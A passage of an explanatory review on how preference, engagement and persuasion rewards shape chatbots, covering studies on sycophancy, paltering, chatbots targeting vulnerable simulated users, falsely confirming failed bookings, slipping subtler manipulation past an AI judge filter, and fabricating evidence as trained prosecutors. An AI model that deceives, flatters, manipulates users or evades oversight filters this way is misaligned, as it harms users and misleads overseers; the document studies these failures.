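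This criticism applies less to the programming result. Training truncated about a third of the prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues doubted that this explained most of the effect. The result still comes from a small 2023 model, so it shows what can happen when rewards are based on too little checking, but not how often current chatbots mislead raters.

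Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct reading answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the increase in false approvals was much smaller. But in the reading task, the chatbot's explanations were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore produce helpful answers that users ignore because they are unconvincing.

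### Claims that no longer depend on the facts

A chatbot can mislead a rater without having any fixed falsehood to defend. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied the idea to chatbots and proposed an index of indifference to truth:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement, measured by a multiple-choice question, and whether it asserts the statement to the user. The index is near 0 if the model's assertions follow its probabilities and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of what its probabilities implied would also score near 0, because consistent lying still depends on those probabilities.

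The main experiment used a simulated shop in which buyers could see prices but had to ask the chatbot about features. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the buyer wanted, lacked it, or had no listed information about that feature. They compared Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded buyers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
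|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, the product information confirmed the feature for 33% of all products. Among products that the chatbot said had the feature, that share was 73% before training but only 39% afterwards, so a buyer would have learned almost nothing from the trained chatbot's claim.

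Training did not seem to make the model much worse at telling whether the feature was present, but it weakened the link between that information and what the chatbot told the buyer, raising the Bullshit Index by 0.285. More than 80% of the chatbot's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

Some of the misleading answers used paltering, which means making true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated loss to buyers associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF. A rater who only checks each sentence for accuracy would miss paltering.

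These results come from small models of an earlier generation, and the shop was an extreme case because buyers rated the conversation before discovering what they had bought. Four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, increased by 27–58% in the shop but by only 4–10% on two broader sets of questions. An AI judge identified this language, and people who labelled the same texts often disagreed, so the smaller increases deserve less weight.

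### AI judges and confident answers

Developers can replace paid raters with an AI judge, but the judge may prefer the same kinds of answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared pairs of its own arguments, and training rewarded the one it judged better. When people strongly preferred one argument and the model reached a consistent verdict, it picked the same argument 93.3% of the time.

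Training made the model more decisive. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and the reward favoured them more than any other stylistic feature measured. On advice questions, the share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. On difficult moral choices, swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%.

Rewarding argument quality improved the model's presentation but not its judgments. The model sided with both parties to the same conflict, depending on who was telling the story, in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Training did not make the model more independent of the user, but it did not increase sycophancy either, so rewarding confident writing does not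 necessarily reward agreement.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference data cannot be the only source of sycophancy, because models show some of it before they are trained on that data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, including pre-trained models and versions from later training stages, and found two behaviors with different origins.

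The first is deference to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pre-trained model shifted towards the option named in the claim, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Much of the shift came from the mere mention of an option, because the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

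The second behavior is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. The further-trained models mostly gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and 6–52% of those they had held most firmly. If the user instead suggested a wrong answer, the further-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases.

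This second behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later preference training with DPO reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it increased at every stage. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot more or less likely to back down, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the direction of the change depends on the reward and the starting model.

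Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure how firmly a model holds its answer by the gap, which is the log-probability of that answer minus that of the user's suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

For example, suppose a pre-trained model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%. The gap in log probability is 2.1, so a push of 2.5 from the user's claim changes the answer. After further training, the model might give the same two options 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. Even a push of 4 would leave the answer unchanged, although the user's claim now influences the model more. Further training widened these gaps considerably, so a low rate of changed answers may reflect greater certainty rather than less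 deference. The same certainty also makes the model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user tries to correct it.

The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions answered with a single letter, so they do not show how larger models behave when they reason before they reply.

### Sycophancy in current models

Measurements published in 2026 do not show a steady fall in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, which covered 30 decisions with the user leaning one way or the other. Newer models were not more sycophantic than older ones. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

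People in that experiment found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was prompted to be even more sycophantic. Their preference for agreement apparently has a limit, so raters who score an answer higher for agreeing a little won't necessarily score it higher still for agreeing more.

Results for individual companies are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise and later fall were both statistically reliable, but the first and last scores were not clearly different. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's own automated audit. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, over about 4,000 investigations of each model. These scores are low and improving, but they cover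 only unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology, so they would not reflect a convincing error that the user had not suggested.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions after a user challenged its answers. Chatbots' progress since then is hard to judge. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, so scores from different tests do not form a single trend. They also noted that existing studies did not examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Averages across models can also hide a bad release, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

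A developer can learn more by running the same test before and after their own preference training. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven closed models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, uses a suitable design. It replays a conversation with only the user's line changed, so the two versions can be compared as a matched pair. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can also record how much changing the user's line shifted them, even when the answer stayed the same.

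## Using live ratings and continued use

Chatbot users produce reward signals when they press thumbs up or down, ask for a different answer, keep chatting, or come back the next day. These signals cost little to collect and come from people with real questions. But users can reward flattery or false reassurance as readily as good advice, and a chatbot may learn which users do this.

### How a reaction becomes training data

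Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would give an answer a heart emoji. The answers came from Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, where users gave a heart to about one answer in 1,000. The researchers collected a million answers, each with the conversation before it, and marked an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. They included enough answers with hearts to make up 10% of the data.

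Developers can label user behavior in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the training of chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One label records whether the user writes again within ten minutes of the chatbot's reply.

Unlike paid raters, who judge every answer they are given, users choose when to react. On Meta AI, heart reactions clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them when saying goodbye. A missing heart is hard to interpret, because the answer may have been bad or the user may have got what they needed. Users usually see only one answer, so they may approve of it without knowing a better one was possible.

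Users have a personal stake in the answer. Someone with a failing laptop will notice if the advice doesn't work, while a contractor rating the same advice may never find out. But that stake can also make an honest answer unwelcome. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely reacted well to them.

When a user returns, the chatbot may also have their earlier messages or a stored profile, so it can learn tricks that work on a particular kind of person. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators on average.

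### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts and randomly assigned live users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
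|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. In one example it answered a greeting with a farewell, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

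Users gave so few hearts to begin with that a 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 answers. Training also changed the answers that nobody rated. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is a large drop for so few extra hearts, although Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained.

Hearts were chosen partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of their first-day answers had 8% higher odds of staying, which would mean a 52% chance rather than 50%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Neither hearts nor continued use shows whether the answers improved anyone's decisions.

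### Simulated users who reward harm

Testing how far a chatbot will go to win approval could harm real users, so Williams and colleagues used simulated ones. They built four environments:

- In therapy conversations, a user describes a temptation, such as smoking, theft or violence, and gives high ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.
- In booking conversations, a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tend to give low ratings when the chatbot mentions the error.
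- In advice conversations, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who try it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political conversations, a user reveals an opinion and rewards agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama 3 8B wrote the users' later messages and gave most of the ratings, but GPT-4o-mini rated the advice conversations. The chatbot also began as a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had trained to be safe.

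The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. It therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which rarely contain two answers to the same prompt. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. KTO then made the chatbot's replies in the high-rated conversations more likely and those in the low-rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

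When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged violence and drug use. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, and users became much more likely to take the harmful action. In the booking conversations, it falsely confirmed bookings, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

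In a more informative test, only some of the therapy users were vulnerable. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and acted appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect persisted when the profiles did not say who was gullible.

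The exact solution for RLHF given earlier applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why so few vulnerable users are enough. If a prompt reveals what kind of user is writing, the optimal reply to a vulnerable user does not depend on what the other 98% reward. With fewer examples from vulnerable users, learning may be slower, but the solution is the same. KTO has a different objective, but it can also learn different behavior for different prompts.

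Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Suppose the chatbot manipulates vulnerable users in 80% of their conversations, and these users have 2% of all conversations. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has a one-in-five chance of seeing no manipulation.

### Why the remedies fell short

The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. These benchmarks did not include the kinds of conversation in which the chatbot had learned to behave harmfully.

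As a first remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot remained harmful in the therapy conversations. The safety examples did improve its benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

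In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This still avoided the low rating for a failed booking, and the judge was less likely to detect it.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge detected much of the harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline examples that passed. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed many of the subtler harmful replies. Any harmful reply that passes the filter can still earn a high rating, so filtering may change the form of manipulation without removing the incentive for it.

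Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so a developer who used it to screen for bad intentions could be misled.

The experiments used small models from 2024 and conversations with only one or two chatbot turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The researchers also conceded that the advice environment was unrealistic. The results show what a chatbot can learn when some users reward harm, but they do not show how many real users would reward it.

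### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably contributed to sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The first of two OpenAI post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy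 in check.

Changes to a reward can be harmless separately but cause trouble together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.18 ahead, but all three put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead. With β = 0.1, training with one change would multiply the odds of a frank answer over a flattering one by about 6, while training with all three would nearly halve those odds.

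OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update:

- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good.
- In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy.
- No test of sycophancy formed part of the release process.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts. The live trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which could favor the same agreeable answers as the new training signal.

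By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a future release even if the measurements looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an optional early trial.

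OpenAI said it would also give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when harm becomes clear after a few days, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice if they never learn what a better answer would have been.

The post-mortems do not establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It also noted that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases. It still considered user feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong.

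### Rewarding longer conversations and return visits

Developers can also reward continued use without asking anyone for a rating. An early example comes from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting, ask for a different reply or give a high star rating. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, usually wrote four possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the average length of conversations by up to 70%.

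In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three rewards with a chatbot that used no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest increase in users who came back, so conversation length was an imperfect proxy even for Chai's commercial goal.

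Most of the useful information in the ratings also seems to have come from replies that users disliked. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%, but one trained to predict four stars had no clear effect.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, and did not measure user benefit. Enjoyment is part of the benefit of an entertainment app, so engagement is a more reasonable proxy for benefit there than in a shop. But engagement would also rise if people stayed out of loneliness or habit and later wished they had stopped.

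In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta pursued engagement more cautiously. It used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select examples for the chatbot to imitate, and considered their use in reinforcement learning an open problem. The main reward was based on paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Paid ratings can therefore also be an engagement signal, if developers ask raters to judge engagement.

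After the public launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement in seven-day tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbot, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used it. Depth counts only people who used the chatbot at least once during the test, so it can rise because occasional users leave. Developers therefore need to check it alongside breadth.

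Version 12, the one failure, was overoptimised. A reward model based on user traffic scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, but one based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Depth fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot used far more emojis. The developers then adopted a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%. This rule helps prevent an unreliable reward model from reducing engagement, but it would not catch a chatbot that increased engagement by making users worse off.

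### Predicting engagement before release

A live test at Meta takes seven days, and the testing schedule doesn't have room for every candidate model. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict the results before any user saw a new version of a deployed assistant. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They used it to score each version's answers to a fixed set of 4,832 examples, then combined the difference in scores with three other features to predict the change in engagement.

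The researchers compared predictions with live results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. The main test covered 113 pairs from the last eight experiments, which ran after the researchers had finalized the prediction formula.

| | Classifier alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Definite predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1 score | 34.3% | 81.1% |

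The remaining predictions were for pairs that showed no clear difference in the live test. The F1 score combines the share of definite predictions that were correct with the share of clear live differences that the method found.

Most of the improvement came from a feature not drawn from the conversations, which was whether the new version was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When the tiers were the same, the full formula's F1 score was 66.7%, against 63.0% for the classifier alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tiers differed, 31 of the classifier's 32 definite predictions were in the wrong direction, so a developer who trained a chatbot on the classifier's score might have reduced the engagement that the score was supposed to predict.

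Predictors of other live signals can be more accurate. Across ten versions of Meta AI, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's average score and the change in heart reactions after release. Developers can use such a predictor to forecast whether users will react more favourably, but it has all the weaknesses of the reaction it predicts.

Li and colleagues state that engagement is not the same as user welfare. They recommend using the formula to decide which versions to test, not which to release. In the laptop example, someone who receives clear instructions for replacing the battery has no reason to return that afternoon, but someone who receives a vague answer may ask again within an hour, so the six-hour label would count the vague answer as the better result.

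### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message can contain much more information than a rating or a return visit. A user may paste an error message produced by the chatbot's code, or point out that it ignored an instruction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train on these messages without a separate reward model.

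Their method goes back to the chatbot's original answer and asks how likely each token would have been if the chatbot had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for a token is:

A = log( P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) )

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose a user asks for only yes or no, the chatbot adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 60% to 10%, A is −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else instead, the probabilities barely change, so the chatbot learns little from it.

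The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, which another team had selected because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on a test of general answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Gains for the other models varied, and the smaller Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at maths and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on both measures, and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

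This method can also adapt a chatbot to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adjusted to the new ones.

The method optimises for what the user's next message implies they wanted. This measures benefit only if the message reveals what happened. If a user replied "The battery check says it's healthy", advice to replace the battery was probably wrong, but "Great, I've ordered the laptop" would show only that the user was convinced. Users who leave without replying provide no signal.

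Users can also be mistaken. Yao and colleagues found that many chatbots give up correct answers after a simple objection. If a wrong objection makes the correct answer less likely in hindsight, this method could train the chatbot to avoid that answer before anyone objects. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the chatbot towards unsafe behavior.

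### What live data can catch

The best argument for live data is that real users encounter problems that developers and paid raters did not anticipate. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The reward model made this worse because it gave higher scores to English answers even when the prompt was in Hindi. The developers built new training examples from failures in live conversations and corrected the reward model with extra preference data, after which the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. They also reduced endlessly repeating replies by 57.8% in live use. Over the whole project, unnecessary refusals of user prompts fell from more than 20% to less than 5%.

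Developers can use live conversations without assuming that an answer helped users because they approved of it. They can collect realistic prompts and find failures in the conversations, then use informed raters or factual checks to determine what a good answer would have been.

Recent conversations may be especially useful, because a chatbot's behavior affects what people ask next. In one comparison, the Meta developers trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

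## Rewarding changes of belief

Hearts, return visits and longer chats show how users reacted to a chatbot, but not whether it changed their minds. A developer who wants a persuasive chatbot can instead reward the change in a listener's belief over a conversation:

reward = μ(final) − μ(initial)

Here μ is the probability the listener assigns to the claim the chatbot is arguing for. If the laptop owner goes from 30% to 80% sure of needing a new machine, the chatbot's reward is 0.5. The reward is the same even if a $90 battery would have fixed the old laptop, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

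### Why developers train for persuasion

Some tasks require a chatbot to convince people. Wei and colleagues note that developers now train leading models to negotiate and run companies, and that researchers have used chatbots to encourage charitable giving and participation in wellness programmes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical counselling, public health and crisis de-escalation as further examples, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) mentions vaccination campaigns and property marketing.

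When a chatbot gives health advice, its goal may match the listener's interests, as when it convinces someone with chest pain to see a doctor. In a sale or negotiation, it pursues the goal of whoever runs it, and the listener may do better by staying unconvinced.

Even when the goal is good, honest persuasion can earn only a limited amount of this reward. Cheng and You build on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender decides what information to reveal to a rational receiver. It requires that the receiver's beliefs after the message average out to their initial belief. Suppose a rational juror knows that 10% of defendants are guilty and knows how the prosecutor selects evidence. Some arguments will raise the juror's estimate above 10%, but others must lower it, so the average reward is zero whatever the prosecutor does. If the average reward is well above zero, either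 the juror's initial estimate was too low or the juror is not allowing for how the prosecutor selects evidence.

A reward for the listener's decision works differently. If the same juror convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the prosecutor can present a damning case against all 10 guilty defendants in every 100 and against 10 of the 90 innocent ones. The juror knows that half the defendants facing such a case are guilty, so convicts all 20. The prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, without raising the juror's average belief in guilt.

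### A prosecutor and an AI juror

Wei and colleagues trained chatbots to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. The trials come from a dataset in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which divides transcripts from London's Old Bailey court (1674 to 1913) into separate items of evidence. The prosecutor sees the full list of items and the juror does not. Fabrication is fairly easy to identify, because a specific fact that is in neither the list nor the description of the charge must be invented.

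The prosecutors were two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen3.5 model. Each trial had three rounds, and after each one the juror reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn juror started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming evidence. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained each prosecutor with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested it on another 100.

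| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, 4B prosecutor | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, 8B prosecutor | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

After training, both prosecutors came close to the largest possible shift, which was 0.9. On average, they moved a juror from 10% to about 96% sure of guilt.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B prosecutor invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. It also claimed that the bag was in a room only one of the men could enter, although according to the evidence list, the key was on the outside of the door. It then told the juror that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. Wei and colleagues call this last tactic belief coercion, meaning that the prosecutor dictates the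 conclusion instead of arguing for it.

The researchers had not asked for any of this, and their standard instructions told the prosecutor to be honest. But they had also told the juror that all evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A juror who believes that has no reason to question a surveillance video in a Victorian pub, so invented evidence can work as well as real evidence. The experiment shows what training can do when the listener cannot detect lies and does not expect them. Fabrication might have worked less well on a more suspicious juror.

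By the end of training, prosecutors fabricated evidence in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with the neutral juror. One likely reason is that the real evidence was often too weak to convince the stubborn juror, so prosecutors had more reward to gain by inventing some.

### The tactics that earned reward

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials against the stubborn juror to find out which tactics went with larger shifts in belief. An AI judge checked each trial for 42 persuasion tactics, 31 of which the researchers considered acceptable and 11 misaligned. Some cases contain stronger evidence, and some prosecutors are more persuasive whatever tactic they use, so the researchers removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions before correlating tactics with shifts in belief.

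Misrepresenting real evidence, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's final belief, and their use increased most during training. Several honest tactics also earned reward, including logical appeal, which means persuading through reasoning. The reward treated equally effective honest and dishonest tactics alike, so training could settle on whichever was easier to discover. A better reward might help, and Wei and colleagues had some success penalising the misaligned tactics.

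These correlations do not prove that a tactic caused the juror to change its mind, because the adjustment removes differences between cases but not between attempts at the same case. A prosecutor might, for example, declare guilt certain only after the argument has already gone well.

The division into acceptable and misaligned tactics is also lenient. It classes time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity, appeals to guilt or fear, and exploiting confirmation bias as acceptable. Some uses of these tactics are manipulative because they pressure people or exploit weaknesses, so the results probably understate how much manipulation the prosecutors used.

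### Fabrications that the chatbot did not recognise

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a prosecutor invents evidence knowing that it is not in the record, and hallucination when the prosecutor has lost track of what the record contains. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked the prosecutors whether each claim about the case was true.

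The researchers questioned the model in two ways. In the direct version, they showed it the case and the evidence list outside the trial. In the other, they returned it to the point in the trial just before the fabrication, where the judge interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully. One of the claims, from the trial of Francis Smith for a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

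Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. Yet later versions of the prosecutor were worse at recognising the same claims as false. Models also made more mistakes when they answered in the middle of the trial than when they were asked directly.

The chatbot therefore seems to fabricate at least some claims without noticing. Its answers during the trial are weaker evidence of this than its answers to the direct question, because a prosecutor that accepts its own false claim in front of the judge may be continuing to deceive, and it has less reason to lie when asked directly. Whether the chatbot is lying or has failed to notice, asking it if it told the truth is a poor check, and comparing its claims with the evidence list is more reliable.

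### From the courtroom to houses and diets

Wei and colleagues tested whether chatbots trained as prosecutors in criminal cases would behave normally in two situations they had never seen in training. In one, a seller who knows whether a house has a garage, a garden and three other features tries to persuade a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist with a short list of facts, such as that exercise helps and that cutting out all carbohydrates does not, advises a patient who wants more energy.

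After courtroom training, both models fabricated substantially more in these conversations, and the 8B model made more than twice as many false claims as before. Training on one persuasive task can therefore make a chatbot less honest in another, even one where false claims could affect someone's health. However, the nutrition test has only 28 versions, all built from the same five facts.

### Persuading people about politics

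In the largest study of persuasion training, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

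The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's belief. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n selection, with a reward model trained on people's changes of opinion instead of raters' preferences.

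| Comparison | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with the reward model or without it | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models with imitation training or without it | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 or from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting replies by predicted belief change made the open models about a third more persuasive, from a base of 7.3 points of opinion change, but slightly less accurate. Models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained an average of only 0.63 points on a base of 9.8. Their replies may be more similar to each other, which would leave the reward model less to choose between.

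The loss of accuracy looks small compared with the sixfold rise in fabrication in the courtroom, but choosing among a dozen replies is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning. Hackenburg and colleagues expect a reward model to persuade better if it has more varied replies to choose from.

The two versions of GPT-4o show a larger trade-off. OpenAI has not published how it trained them, and there is no sign that it was aiming for political persuasion. A developer can apparently make a chatbot more persuasive and less accurate without rewarding belief change.

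### Facts that persuade and facts that are false

Persuasion and accuracy seem to conflict because the most effective way to persuade participants was to give them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

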